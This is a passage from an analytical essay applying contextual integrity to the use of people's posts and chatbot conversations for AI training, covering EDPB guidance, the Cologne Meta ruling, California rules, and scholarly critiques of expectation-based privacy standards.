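The White House's 2012 privacy bill of rights included a principle called "respect for context", under which companies should respect the context in which people provided their data. It covered the same ground as two older rules, which required a company to state its purpose when it collected data and then keep to that purpose. Nissenbaum points out that these rules were weak because the company could choose any purpose it liked. The rules on how much data it could collect and how well it had to protect the data also depended on that purpose. Respect for context would improve on the older rules only if companies could not also choose the context.

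Nissenbaum compares the four readings of "context" by asking what each would let a phone company do with the content of its customers' calls.

| What "context" means | What the phone company could do with calls |
|---|---|
| The technology | Anything its equipment makes possible |
| The company's business model | Anything profitable, such as scanning calls for clues about what customers might buy, or selling access to them |
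| The industry | Whatever phone companies generally do, which may be stricter because they want to keep their customers |
| The social sphere | Listen only as far as it must to run the service and protect its property |

American law is closest to the last row. It bars phone companies from monitoring calls at random except to check their equipment and the quality of the service. Nissenbaum admires this compromise because looser rules could discourage people from discussing intimate, political or commercial matters by phone, which would make the network less useful to everyone. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could read some conversations to find out why the chatbot's answers fail, but it would need a further justification to use them to build an unrelated product.

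Nissenbaum suggested adding the word "social" before "context" in the principle. Congress never enacted the bill of rights, so no court had to choose between the readings.

### Legitimate interest in Europe

European law does contain a general test. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for using personal data. Consent is one ground. Legitimate interest is another, and AI developers often rely on it for training. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained in its Opinion 28/2024 how to apply this ground to AI models. According to the EDPB (2024), a company must meet three conditions:

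1. It has a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. It needs the personal data. If a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, the company fails this condition.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the company's interest.

The third condition is the balancing test. A regulator considers what is at stake for people, how the use is likely to affect them, what they could reasonably expect, and any extra protection the company offers. Much of this resembles the moral evaluation in contextual integrity. The opinion gives weight to benefits such as better access to health care, and to the danger that mass scraping will make people feel watched and censor themselves.

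But the test does not cover whether a use serves the purposes of the setting the data came from. If members of Rosa's forum stopped describing their symptoms because they feared scraping, a regulator could count this as a loss to their freedom of expression. The regulator would have no obvious way to weigh the damage to the forum as a place where patients help one another.

The GDPR's preamble calls for assessing whether people could reasonably expect, at the time and in the context of the collection, that a company might use their data for a particular purpose. "Expect" sounds predictive, but "reasonably" lets judges consider what people were entitled to expect as well as what they would have guessed. Under the preamble, if people could not reasonably expect the use, their interests "could" override the company's, so an unexpected use is not automatically unlawful.

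For training, the EDPB lists the circumstances that bear on expectations:

- whether the data was public, and whether people knew it was online at all;
- whether they had any relationship with the developer, and of what kind;
- the nature of the service and the context in which someone collected the data;
- the website or service it came from, and the privacy settings available there;
- the further uses that the model might have.

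For deployment, the opinion also lets a regulator consider whether a company uses someone's data only to adapt the service to that person or to change the service for all customers. This distinction separates answering a user's message from training on it.

In Rosa's case, the factors on the list support both sides. The post was public, which favors the developer. But Rosa had no relationship with the developer, she was writing to other patients, and a general-purpose model has uses that nobody on the forum could have foreseen in 2016. The opinion doesn't assign fixed weights to the factors, so two regulators could agree on these facts and still disagree about the result.

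A developer that would otherwise fail the balancing test can try to pass it by adding safeguards. The EDPB's examples include an unconditional opt-out before training starts, a delay between collecting the data and using it, and following robots.txt. A developer could also exclude websites on especially sensitive subjects, which would probably keep its crawler off Rosa's forum. Safeguards count only if they go beyond what the law already requires. If a company trains a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data and, in some cases, the model.

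### Meta's training on public posts

The EDPB wrote its opinion because of a dispute about Meta. In June 2024 Meta announced that from 26 June it would train AI on the public posts of adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. It postponed the plan after regulators raised concerns, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, asked the EDPB for guidance. In April 2025 Meta announced a revised plan, under which training would start on 27 May and include comments, photographs and videos that users had made public at any time in the past.

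A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. When the court published its reasons, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that Meta had been training on the posts since the planned date.

The court held that users could reasonably expect their material to be used for AI training only if they had posted it since 26 June 2024, the starting date in Meta's first announcement. Meta then postponed the plan, but the court thought the announcement had made the company's intention clear.

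For older posts, the court found no such expectation. For a long time, most people knew nothing about AI training. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they might have expected developers to scrape the open web. But social networks, including Meta's, often protect accounts against scraping, which gave users a reason to think their posts would be treated differently. The court also refused to infer legitimate expectations from the fact that large AI companies scrape the web, since an industry's habits may be abusive. Here it was plainly considering what people were entitled to expect as well as what they might have predicted.

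Meta still won on the older posts too. Users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private, and the court thought most could do so easily. Anyone could already see the posts, Meta had removed some identifying details, and one person's information was unlikely to reappear in the model's answers. The court also gave extra weight to Meta's interest because the EU has declared it wants to lead the world in trustworthy AI.

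This reasoning is weakest for people who appear in other users' posts. The court acknowledged that they could not object for themselves, but considered the intrusion slight enough to allow. The GDPR also generally bans the use of health information and other sensitive data without a specific exception. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court held that an exception applies when users reveal such information about themselves in a public post. If the information is about somebody else, the ban applies only after that person asks for its removal. A woman whose brother mentions her bipolar disorder on Facebook would therefore have to find the post before she could ask. The court was unsure about this rule and left open whether to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice in the main proceedings.

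Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, was much more critical. According to Taylor Wessing, which had an observer at the hearing, the authority argued that posts are not public if people must log in to see them. It also argued that users could not have foreseen the training when they wrote the older posts, because they had stored those posts on the platform to communicate with other people. It distinguished improving an existing service from building a separate model that anyone can use, and thought that users could expect the training only from 27 May 2025, when it began. Before that date, the authority had opened urgent proceedings to ban Meta from using Germans' data, with the ban to last at least three months.

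The Irish regulator let Meta proceed after the company improved its notices and objection forms, and required a report on the safeguards in October 2025. Consumer groups argued that Meta should have asked for consent, and noyb cited its survey to argue that many users could not reasonably expect the training. Whether the law requires consent or only a chance to object probably determines whether most of the posts are used. Taylor Wessing expects that many users would never opt in, but most would not opt out either.

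Contextual integrity helps show where the court and the Hamburg authority disagreed. The court treated training as another use of posts that anybody could already read, so it relied mostly on the type of information and its public status. The Hamburg authority paid more attention to the platform's purpose and to who could see a post, and its analysis is closer to Nissenbaum's.

The Cologne judgment is a weaker precedent than its detail suggests. The court reached it in expedited proceedings, where Meta only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not. The court also considered only posts on Meta's own platforms, and noted that scraping would intrude more deeply on people's rights because Meta's safeguards would not apply.

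### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2023, come closer than most laws to making reasonable expectations the main standard. A business may use personal information for a purpose the consumer would reasonably expect, or for another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which it collected the information. In either case, the use must be necessary and proportionate. The business needs consent for any other use.

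The regulations list five factors that determine what a consumer reasonably expects:

- the relationship between the consumer and the business;
- the type, nature and amount of information;
- its source and how the business collects or processes it;
- how specific, explicit, prominent and clear the business's disclosures were;
- how obvious it is to the consumer that other companies are involved.

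The regulations illustrate compatibility with two examples. A company may use customers' information to fix errors in the service they asked for, because that use is closely linked to what they expected. The link is weak if a cloud storage company uses its customers' information to develop an unrelated face recognition service. Using chatbot users' information to train the chatbot's successor falls between these examples, since users asked one model for an answer and the company is building another that does much the same job.

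But California's privacy law excludes information that a business reasonably believes the consumer lawfully made available to the general public, so Rosa's post would probably fall outside the test. In Europe, a post's being public is only one factor to weigh against others. For scraped training data, this difference matters more than anything in the two lists of factors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy. The FTC had applied the same idea in 2004, when it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons for children. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers under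 a revised policy.

This approach holds companies to the promises they made when people handed over their data. It would do little for customers of a company that had reserved the right from the start to train on everything, and nothing for people like Rosa, to whom the developer never promised anything. It also would not clearly apply to Anthropic's 2025 change of terms, because Anthropic asked its users directly and let them refuse.

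### The legal factors and the five parameters

The European and Californian lists cover much of what an analyst using contextual integrity would record.

| Parameter | Opinion 28/2024 | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Whether the person gave the data to the developer directly or it came from another source | The source of the information |
| Recipient | The person's relationship with the developer, if any | The relationship with the business, and how obvious the role of other companies is |
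| Data subject | Whether people know that their data is online | No separate factor |
| Information type | Whether the data was public; its sensitivity counts elsewhere in the balancing test | Type, nature and amount |
| Transmission principle | Privacy settings, the context of collection and what the developer told people | The method of collection and the clarity of disclosures |
| Use, the proposed sixth parameter | The possible further uses of the model | The purpose that the business wants to justify |

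Both lists work poorly when the data subject isn't the user, because they mostly assume that the person who supplied the information is the person it describes. When a user tells a chatbot about her sister's illness, the user's relationship with the company, her settings and the notices she saw are almost no evidence of what the sister could expect. The EDPB does at least allow a regulator to ask whether the sister knows that the company has the information, though in most cases she doesn't.

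More fundamentally, contextual integrity has a second stage that the legal lists lack. After using the parameters to describe a flow, an analyst compares it with the norms of the context. A judge who has considered every factor must still decide what a reasonable person would expect, and neither list directs the judge to ask what patients, teachers or friends consider appropriate. Judges may instead rely on their own sense of what is normal online. They could also use vignette surveys, if the questions asked what a company should do as well as what respondents thought it would do.

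### Can notice alone make a use expected?

According to the EDPB, a company does not show that people could reasonably expect a use of their data merely by giving them all the information the GDPR requires, or by mentioning training in its privacy policy. But a failure to inform people can help to show that they did not expect the use. This asymmetry is sensible because nobody can expect a use that the company concealed and that they had no other reason to suspect, whereas many people will miss or misunderstand even a truthful notice about a complicated technology.

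The Cologne court considered the EDPB's factors but came close to the opposite answer. Suppose a user posted two public holiday photographs on the same platform, one on 25 June 2024 and the other two days later, and could object to the use of either. The court would say that she could reasonably expect Meta to train on the second but not the first, although the only relevant difference is that the date in Meta's announcement fell between them.

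Under the ruling, giving notice was not enough, and Meta still had to show a legitimate interest and a need for the data. But the court held that the balance favoured Meta for users' own posts after that date, because users had to expect the training. It made no difference whether a particular user had read the announcement. Even in 2025, after Meta had sent notifications and emails, most users in noyb's survey did not remember seeing them.

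If notice can do this much, a company can largely decide what its users will reasonably expect in future. It could announce in January that from March it will use public posts to estimate how reliable people are as tenants. The use might still fail because of the harm it would do, but the company could argue that people who continued to post in March had expected it. The expectations factor would protect only older data and, on the Cologne court's reasoning, might not be enough to protect even that. For newer data, reasonable expectations would largely match the company's terms of service.

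California's regulations suggest a better way to treat notice, because they make its clarity and prominence one of five factors. A judge could ask how many people probably saw the notice, whether they would have understood it, and what they could do about it without losing the service. A pop-up that a user answers before uploading a file could then change what she reasonably expects, while a press release would change very little. Notice would still be relevant mainly to predictive expectations. Under contextual integrity, telling people about a flow changes its transmission principle, and someone must still judge whether the new flow is appropriate.

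Notice is harder to arrange for scraped data, because the developer usually has no way to contact the people concerned. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI in July 2026, with public comments open until 30 October, according to PPC Land. Under the draft, as summarized by the law firm Reed Smith, a developer excused from contacting each person would still have to publish as complete a list as possible of the websites it scraped, with the dates of collection. Ideally, people could search the list by domain name. Rosa could use it to find out whether a developer had copied her forum, which would help her to object. But she would be learning in 2026 about scraping done in 2023, so the list could not affect what she expected when she wrote the post.

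### Proposed changes to the GDPR

European lawmakers may soon make expectations less important in these cases. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR, to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed on their version on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their version keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

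According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, a proposed Article 88bis of the GDPR would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Developers often rely on that ground already, but lawyers have disputed whether they may. The article would write the practice into law.

How much would change depends on whether the balancing test survives. noyb thinks it effectively would not, and Max Schrems of noyb called the plan "digital expropriation". In *AI*, a statement from 23 October, noyb argues that the text automatically treats AI companies' interests as overriding, even for data that people entered decades ago or data about people who were never their customers. The safeguards that the member states mention, such as the right to object in certain cases, would apply anyway.

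noyb campaigns against the proposal, and its reading may be too pessimistic. The new article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which contains the balancing test, so a court could conclude that the test still applies. In that case, the article would mostly confirm what the EDPB and the Cologne court already accept, that a company can have a legitimate interest in training AI. If noyb is right, it would no longer matter what Rosa could expect in 2016, because the legislature would have settled the balance in advance for every developer and every kind of forum.

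The article is not yet law. The European Parliament still has to adopt a position and then negotiate with the member states and the Commission. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported in early October that the groups in Parliament still disagreed widely, and KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Meanwhile, regulators still apply the existing test. On 10 November 2026 the EDPB adopted the final version of its general guidelines on legitimate interest, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

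## Can expectations be a standard when the technology is new and companies shape them?

The Cologne court let Meta's announcement help determine what its users could reasonably expect. Contextual integrity ought to be harder for a company to influence, because it relies on norms that patients, teachers or friends have worked out among themselves. But a new technology may arrive before anyone has a norm about it, and a company that runs the technology for long enough may create the norm. Several critics think these problems make the theory unreliable as a standard, or even dangerous.

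### Web search and the library

Search engines log what people look for. In the 2010 book, Nissenbaum judged this practice by comparing web search with a library. American librarians treat what a reader borrows or looks up as strictly confidential, and people use libraries and search engines for much the same reason, to find things out. Nissenbaum concluded that search companies should treat searches as equally confidential.

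Prégent (2025) argues in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* that this comparison contradicts the theory behind it, contextual integrity (CI). On Nissenbaum's account, a norm deserves respect because people in one context shaped it over time to serve that context's purposes. Librarians' confidentiality developed in libraries, so that reason for respecting it no longer holds when an analyst applies it to the web.

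An analyst could also choose a different comparison. Nissenbaum picked the library because it is a public store of knowledge, but Prégent points out that so are newspapers, television news, magazines and the Yellow Pages, and their norm is open access. Compared with a magazine, a search company that tracks its users might not seem to break any norm, and the analysis would end there. A company could therefore look for the comparison that gives the answer it wants.

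Prégent quotes Nissenbaum as calling the library a "complete comparison point" for web search. The sentence in the book calls it a "plausible if not complete" one, so Nissenbaum knew the analogy was imperfect. In a 2011 essay on online privacy, Nissenbaum goes further and denies that the internet is a separate context. People bank, worship and study there, and the norms of each activity still apply. A customer can expect a bank's website to follow the same rules as its branch. On this view, looking up the symptoms of syphilis online is the same activity as looking them up in a library, so the same norms apply directly.

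That reply works well for web search, but it requires the analyst to decide which activities are the same. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis describes having to hand over a driving licence to get a child a library card in Iowa, and asks whether Google, if it is like a library, may demand identification before every search. An analyst can answer by asking what each norm is for. A library presumably identifies borrowers so that it can get its books back, and that reason doesn't apply to a search engine, which lends nothing. Confidentiality protects people's freedom to read about whatever they like, which matters in both places.

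Prégent would rather settle the context before the analysis begins and allow comparisons only within it. An analyst could then compare a library's paper records with its computer records, but not with Google's logs. This would stop companies from choosing a lenient analogy. It would also leave the theory unable to assess many new technologies, which Prégent accepts.

### Does anyone have a norm about AI training?

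Prégent's larger claim is that contextual integrity cannot assess "socially disruptive technologies", those that severely change the norms and values of the context they enter. Earlier examples include the contraceptive pill, civil aviation and the World Wide Web. During such a change, the old norms no longer apply and new ones have not yet settled, so an analyst has no norms to judge the technology by. Only a retrospective analysis might work, and that could be too late for data contributors because a developer cannot easily remove their data from a finished model.

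Nissenbaum had already conceded part of this in 2019. She wrote that new kinds of information and new companies appear so fast, in mobile health for example, that it may be impossible to find the relevant entrenched norms. In such cases, she argued, contextual integrity "fares no worse" than other accounts in which social norms play a role. That is true, but it leaves out consent, a rival standard that does not need an established norm, since people can refuse a practice even when it is entirely new.

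The same article contains a stronger reply. Nissenbaum had come to think that an analyst does not need to find an earlier counterpart to a new practice. It may be enough to describe the flow with the five parameters and then assess the interests, values and purposes at stake. The analyst can then still use contextual integrity to judge a new technology, but the judgment will depend much less on what contributors expect.

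Whether AI training is such a case depends on which part of it we consider. When the crawler copied Rosa's forum in 2023, patients were still using the forum to help one another. An analyst can compare the copying with the forum's own norms about who may take members' stories and why, as Prégent allows. The next step, in which a model learns from the text, has no close precedent, and the available analogies support different conclusions.

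| If training is like... | The norm would be | Was it acceptable to train on Rosa's post? |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor reading the thread | Anyone may learn from what they read | Yes |
| A search engine copying the page | Copying is fine if it brings people to the forum | Probably not, since a chatbot may keep them away |
| A scientist studying patients | Get ethical approval and protect identities | No, because the developer did neither |
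| A publisher printing patients' stories | Ask first, and perhaps pay | No |

Three of these comparisons count against the developer, but someone else could easily draw up a table in which three favoured it. Prégent warns about this manipulation, and it is a good reason to give the forum's own norms more weight than any analogy.

Conversations with chatbots are a harder case because a user may think of the chatbot as a search engine, a therapist, a diary or a friend, and the norms for each differ. *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, a book chapter about internet-connected devices, observes that norms for digital personal assistants are only just emerging. Prégent admits to having no clear threshold for how much disruption puts a technology beyond the theory, so a developer cannot tell whether the theory still covers chatbots.

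### Which norm should prevail?

Even within one context, norms can conflict. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA Patriot Act gave the American government a way to obtain library records. Prégent argues that an analyst could have treated this law, rather than the librarians' own code, as the source of the prevailing norm. Government access to records of what people read would then have conformed to the library's norms.

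Nissenbaum's choice of the librarians' code is easier to defend than this suggests. Libraries exist so that people can read and inquire freely, and confidentiality serves that purpose directly. Preventing terrorism is important, but it isn't what a library is for, so it belongs with the wider political values that an analyst weighs later. A worried analyst in 2002 might still have concluded that security mattered more, so honest people can apply the theory carefully and disagree.

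In *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, the sociologist Rule (2019) objects more generally that most social norms are volatile and contested, particularly where practices are changing quickly. Many readings of the "correct" norm are possible, and thinkers tend to adopt the one that suits their existing values. Rule thinks contextual integrity appeals to policymakers partly because of this flexibility, which lets them calm disputes between privacy advocates and companies without producing a rule that both sides accept.

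The same problem affects a context's purposes. Nissenbaum says that American health care exists to relieve suffering, cure illness and promote health. Prégent, drawing on Rule, replies that someone who looked at how the system runs, largely as a market, could conclude that its dominant values are efficient diagnosis and getting drugs on sale quickly. Sharing patients' records with drug companies looks much better under the second description. Nissenbaum seems to be describing what health care ought to be for, and the theory doesn't explain how an analyst can derive that from how health care works.

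Surveys are the best answer to the charge that analysts choose the norms they like, because analysts can use them to check a claimed norm against what people in the context think. Martin and Nissenbaum found that people with different general attitudes to privacy had similar ideas about what counts as a violation. But individual ratings varied widely in the ChatGPT survey, so surveys may show that people share no norm about a contested use.

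Rule also sets a high bar, since hardly any moral standard leads all conscientious people to the same answer. Consent doesn't, because people disagree about whether leaving a switch on counts as agreeing. Contextual integrity can at least help people find out what they disagree about. Two analysts who reach different verdicts on Rosa's post might find that they disagree only about whether a company counts as "anyone who finds the thread". They could then put that question to the forum's members. If the members are split, a developer with a training run next month still has to decide what to do.

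### How companies might win in court

Disagreement among philosophers does little harm, but Diamantis, a law professor, asks what would happen if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal rule, a question few scholars have raised. Diamantis searched a legal database and found 151 publications since 2019 that mentioned the theory. Only ten of them criticised it and chose another framework.

A neutral judge in a case between Google and someone who uses its search engine would first have to name the context. The user would say she was doing research. Google would say she was a consumer of its services, and its advertisers and the owners of the websites in the results would describe the context differently again. Diamantis thinks all of them would be partly right, and that contextual integrity gives the judge no reason to prefer the user's description.

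The judge must then weigh values such as freedom, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth, with no ranking among them. Simpler theories make at least some cases easy. A company that never disclosed a practice, for example, has clearly broken a rule that requires consent. Under contextual integrity, the judge would still have to consider whether efficiency or security justified the practice.

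Such uncertainty favours the side with more money. Companies can hire good lawyers and most of the few experts who understand the data flows, and they can argue for the same position in every court. They also design the platforms, so they influence what looks normal long before a trial. Diamantis adds that an unsure judge will look for written evidence of what both sides expected, and often the only document will be the company's privacy policy. The standard could then end up relying on the terms of service it was supposed to replace.

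Judges' mistakes would also accumulate in companies' favor. If a judge wrongly forbids a company to train on its users' conversations, the company can shorten the retention period, change a few other details and try again. If a judge wrongly allows it, other companies copy the practice, people get used to it, and a later judge finds that training conforms to the prevailing norm. Diamantis calls this a one-way ratchet. Precedent would do little to stop it, because a ruling about a patients' forum would offer little guidance on cases about a school or a bank.

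All this is a prediction about a rule that American courts have not adopted. The European disputes over Meta are partly consistent with that prediction. In Cologne, Meta won against a consumer organisation under a similarly open-ended balancing test. In Oslo, in a case largely about market power, Meta lost to publishers whose association represents almost the whole Norwegian press. Two rulings under different laws can't show that money and organisation decide such cases, and those advantages would help a litigant under almost any standard.

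Diamantis does not defend a rival theory. The article accepts that consent-based rules have already let companies do much as they please, and allows that contextual integrity may be the best theory available, perhaps because it would erode privacy more slowly than the others. It considers three changes that might limit the damage:

- Courts could define the context from the viewpoint of one party, such as the person the data describes.
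- The theory could rank its values, for instance by putting individual dignity first unless the stakes for efficiency or security are very high.
- The law could forbid a few practices everywhere, such as face recognition in public spaces, however used to them people become.

Diamantis doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity. A general ban on a few practices seems easiest to combine with the theory, because it would leave ordinary cases unchanged. It resembles the minimum standard of dignity that Roemmich and colleagues proposed. Favouring one party's viewpoint would help Rosa against a developer, but a court would also have to decide whose view counts when a chatbot user and the sister she describes see the conversation differently.

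A developer that adopts contextual integrity voluntarily never has to face a judge, but this makes the problem worse in one respect, because the developer identifies the context, chooses the norm and weighs the values with nobody arguing the other side.

### Old norms and unfair norms

Contextual integrity favors settled norms by default, and critics worry that it protects bad norms along with good ones. This charge of conservatism led to an exchange between two philosophers of technology. In 2022, O'Neill proposed extending the theory from privacy to everything people value. Under this proposal, a context has integrity to the extent that its norms and practices advance its members' shared ends, and evaluators should be careful about changing an old norm when nobody fully understands what it does.

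van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, replied that some technologies do great harm without breaking any norm. Coal plants damaged the climate, but the societies that built them had no norm against it. A technology can also strengthen an existing injustice while respecting every custom. For example, warehouse managers have long recorded how fast their staff work. If an AI system uses the same records to tell the same managers whom to dismiss, each flow may look familiar although the managers have gained a great deal of power. van de Poel adds that a norm may survive because it serves the powerful, so its age does not show that it serves everyone.

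Social media raise a different difficulty because they mix friendship, work and public debate until people no longer know which norms to follow. Van de Poel thinks we may need new norms for them, and that we cannot use existing norms to decide whether we should want technology to blur these boundaries at all.

O'Neill replied in *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023), granting that some harmful technologies don't threaten contextual integrity. But the procedure ends with the evaluator's own judgement, which may draw on ethical principles the society doesn't share. For example, an evaluator could condemn the coal plants because nature has value in itself. The evaluator can also find that society as a whole has low integrity if blurred contexts stop people from achieving what they want.

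According to O'Neill, a norm deserves more deference if it is old, because people have had time to notice and reduce its bad effects. It deserves less if we understand its effects well, or if circumstances have changed a great deal since it arose. Medical confidentiality deserves more deference by these tests than norms about the use of public forum posts, which are only a few decades old and arose before anyone could train a language model on the whole web.

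This is a convincing defence against the charge of blind conservatism, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants a standard based on contributors' expectations, because the final decision now rests on the evaluator's values. Nissenbaum's reply to critics who see entrenched norms as the work of the powerful has the same problem. She hopes that careful evaluation is as likely as any method to expose "the tyranny of convention", but an evaluation that did so would give the analyst a reason to overrule what people expect.

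McDonald and Forte (2020) argue in *The Politics of Privacy Theories* that vulnerable people have no voice in deciding which level of privacy is appropriate, so an analysis based on norms can miss what they need. Suppose a social network has 1,000 users, of whom 40 are hiding from violent former partners. A survey asks whether the company may train a model to guess where photographs were taken. Among the other 960 users, 600 say yes, but only 2 of the 40 do. Overall, about 60% approve, and the answers of the 40 people who could be killed as a result barely affect that figure.

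Poverty can also hide objections. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise research on young people's use of ChatGPT by Dudas and colleagues, who describe cases from Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia in which cost can force people to share an account. Anyone with the password may then see the others' questions about health or relationships. The researchers call these "impossible choices". If sharing becomes common, an observer might conclude that these young people have a relaxed norm about who reads their conversations.

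The moral evaluation can correct for this because it considers how badly a practice would hurt each group as well as how many people mind. But whoever does the evaluation has to know that the 40 users exist. A developer would need to ask vulnerable groups separately, without exposing them further, and treat a serious danger to a few people as more than a minority opinion.

### How acceptance can drift

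Norms can also change because a company keeps breaking them. Suppose a chatbot company trains on users' conversations unless they opt out. In 2026, a survey asks 100 users whether this is appropriate, and 40 say yes. The company continues the practice. When the survey is repeated in 2031, 55 say yes. If a use is acceptable only when most people find it appropriate, the practice was wrong in 2026 but is acceptable in 2031, even though the company has added no safeguards and nobody has offered a new argument.

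Very few people need to change their minds each year to produce this result. The survey found 60 people who didn't accept the practice in 2026 and 45 in 2031. If the same share of the remaining objectors came to accept it each year, that share would be about 5.6%, since 60 × 0.944⁵ ≈ 45. At that rate, objectors would stop being the majority during the fourth year.

The numbers are invented, and a real increase could have several causes.

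| Why more people say yes | Is it a reason to change the verdict? |
|---|---|
| They have learned that models rarely repeat anyone's conversations | Yes, because this bears on the harm |
| They are tired of objecting | No |
| The objectors have left the service, so the survey misses them | No |
| Newer users have never known a chatbot that worked differently | Not by itself, since they have had nothing to compare it with |

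A survey that collects only ratings cannot distinguish these causes. The 2026 study of AI inferences suggests that resignation doesn't always turn into approval, but a company that counts "yes" answers has little reason to check whether it has.

Companies could exploit this. Diamantis argues that people resist sudden changes, so a company that moves in small steps may never meet much opposition, and each step becomes the norm for judging the next. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) see the same pattern across privacy law, where the threshold for rejecting an invasive practice keeps moving and the test becomes whatever people will tolerate. Nissenbaum admits in her 2010 book that the theory appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", but she hopes that strong social contexts will prevent them.

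Expectations can withstand commercial pressure better in some contexts than in others. Doctors have professional bodies, written codes and long training, which help keep confidentiality in place when somebody offers money for patients' records. Chatbot users have nothing similar. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Contexts are Political*, argue that contextual integrity needs a better account of power over norms. They borrow from field theory, a branch of sociology that studies how established groups and challengers compete, and treat information infrastructure as economic capital used in competition over social norms. A company that owns the infrastructure can set a default for millions of people, while a user who objects can change only her own settings.

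### Fixing a baseline date

Judging data by the norms that applied when people shared it would stop a company from benefiting when norms drift. Conversations from 2026 would stay protected by the 2026 verdict, whatever people said in 2031. This rule would also suit Rosa, who could not have known in 2016 what people would accept in 2023.

The rule does not help with new data, because conversations from 2031 would fall under the norms of 2031. Using a single date for all data, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, would solve that problem, but people who had since learned something relevant would have no influence, and any unfair norm from 2022 would become permanent.

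O'Neill's advice about the age of norms suggests a compromise. A norm that formed in five years under a company's default settings deserves little deference, particularly when we know how it arose. The company could still argue that the practice is right, but it would have to show benefits and safeguards rather than rely on the 55%.

### Relying on the moral evaluation

The second stage of contextual integrity seems well protected against drift, because it weighs interests, values and purposes rather than counting opinions. If those are the same in 2031 as in 2026, its answer should be too. Prégent objects that a practice reaches this stage only if it breaks a norm. Once the norm has shifted, training on conversations conforms to it, so nobody carries out the evaluation.

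An analyst can avoid this trap by evaluating important practices whether or not they break a norm. Nissenbaum allows for this in her 2019 article, where she says that the moral legitimacy of the norms themselves is open to evaluation. Getting people to do it is harder. A 2017 review that Nissenbaum co-wrote, which Diamantis cites, found that none of the computer science papers it covered had based their technical work on the normative part of the theory. The reason is apparently that engineers find the theory's five parameters easier to build into a system than a judgement about fairness.

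The evaluation is also most exposed to Rule's objection, because people disagree about values at least as much as about norms. A company that wanted to keep training could emphasise better medical advice for everyone, while its critics could emphasise autonomy. Making the decision at the second stage therefore protects it from changing habits but makes it depend more on who carries out the evaluation.

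### Asking people to deliberate

Public deliberation might reduce that dependence. A developer could pay an independent body to convene, say, 50 members of patients' forums. They would hear from engineers, doctors and people harmed by a leak, then publish a decision and their reasons for it. If a later panel reversed the decision, everyone could see whether it had learned something new or had just got used to the practice. Participants would also know far more than people who rate a vignette in a few seconds.

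Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that many projects at the 2026 symposium on contextual integrity also looked beyond individual choice, to community norms and collective decision-making among other things. One study they describe shows why a group's decision needs limits. Borradaile, LeClerc and Kretschmer interviewed 40 activists from 33 organisations about how their groups communicate. Some groups may deliberately avoid privacy-protecting technology because they want to appear open and mainstream. That can be sensible for a movement, but the risk may fall mainly on a member with an insecure immigration status or a hostile employer.

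A panel on AI training could make the same mistake. To reduce that risk, it could reserve places for people at particular risk, and individuals could keep a right to refuse whatever the panel decided. Whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefing papers could also sway the panel, and a company that can influence a whole population's expectations can influence 50 people. Deliberation is slow and expensive, so a developer could use it for a few important questions, such as whether to train on health forums, but not for every source.

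### Context gaming and data minimisation

Another safeguard is a test that does not depend on expectations. In a talk that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe proposed combining contextual integrity with data minimisation. Under this GDPR rule, a company may collect and use only as much personal data as it needs for a stated purpose. Apthorpe calls the weakness of contextual integrity "context gaming", in which a company shapes what users expect, or uses misleading design, until a questionable flow of information looks normal.

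Data minimisation has a different weakness, because a company can define its purpose so broadly that almost any data seems necessary. Apthorpe argues that each approach can catch abuses that the other misses, and uses Discord's age checks and Meta's AI-driven advertising to show that the two can lead to different verdicts.

Suppose a messaging service has to keep children out of certain channels, so it asks every user for a face scan and stores it. After a few years, users may be so used to this that they would call it appropriate in a survey. Under data minimisation, the service would still have to justify keeping the scans when it only needs to know that someone is over 18.

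The same question applies to the company whose acceptance rating rose from 40% to 55%. Does it need conversations about debt and illness to improve its chatbot, or could it use volunteers' conversations, or text that it has paid people to write? The answer may change as the technology does, but not because users have grown tired of objecting. The company might reply that its purpose is "to build the most capable model possible", for which every conversation helps. Data minimisation provides little basis for objecting to a purpose that broad. Contextual integrity provides a stronger one, because the judgement depends on whether someone who wanted advice about her debts told the chatbot about them for that purpose.

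The pairing fails if a company games both tests, and it is well placed to try because it designs the screens that shape expectations and writes the statement of purpose. If users have come to expect that everything they type will be used to build better models, that broad purpose will look normal as well as necessary. The two tests work better if somebody outside the company sets the purpose, or can at least reject one that is too broad.

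## Can language models tell which information flows people find appropriate?

Surveys and panels can show what people consider appropriate, but only for a small number of information flows. The number of possible flows is enormous because the options for each parameter multiply.

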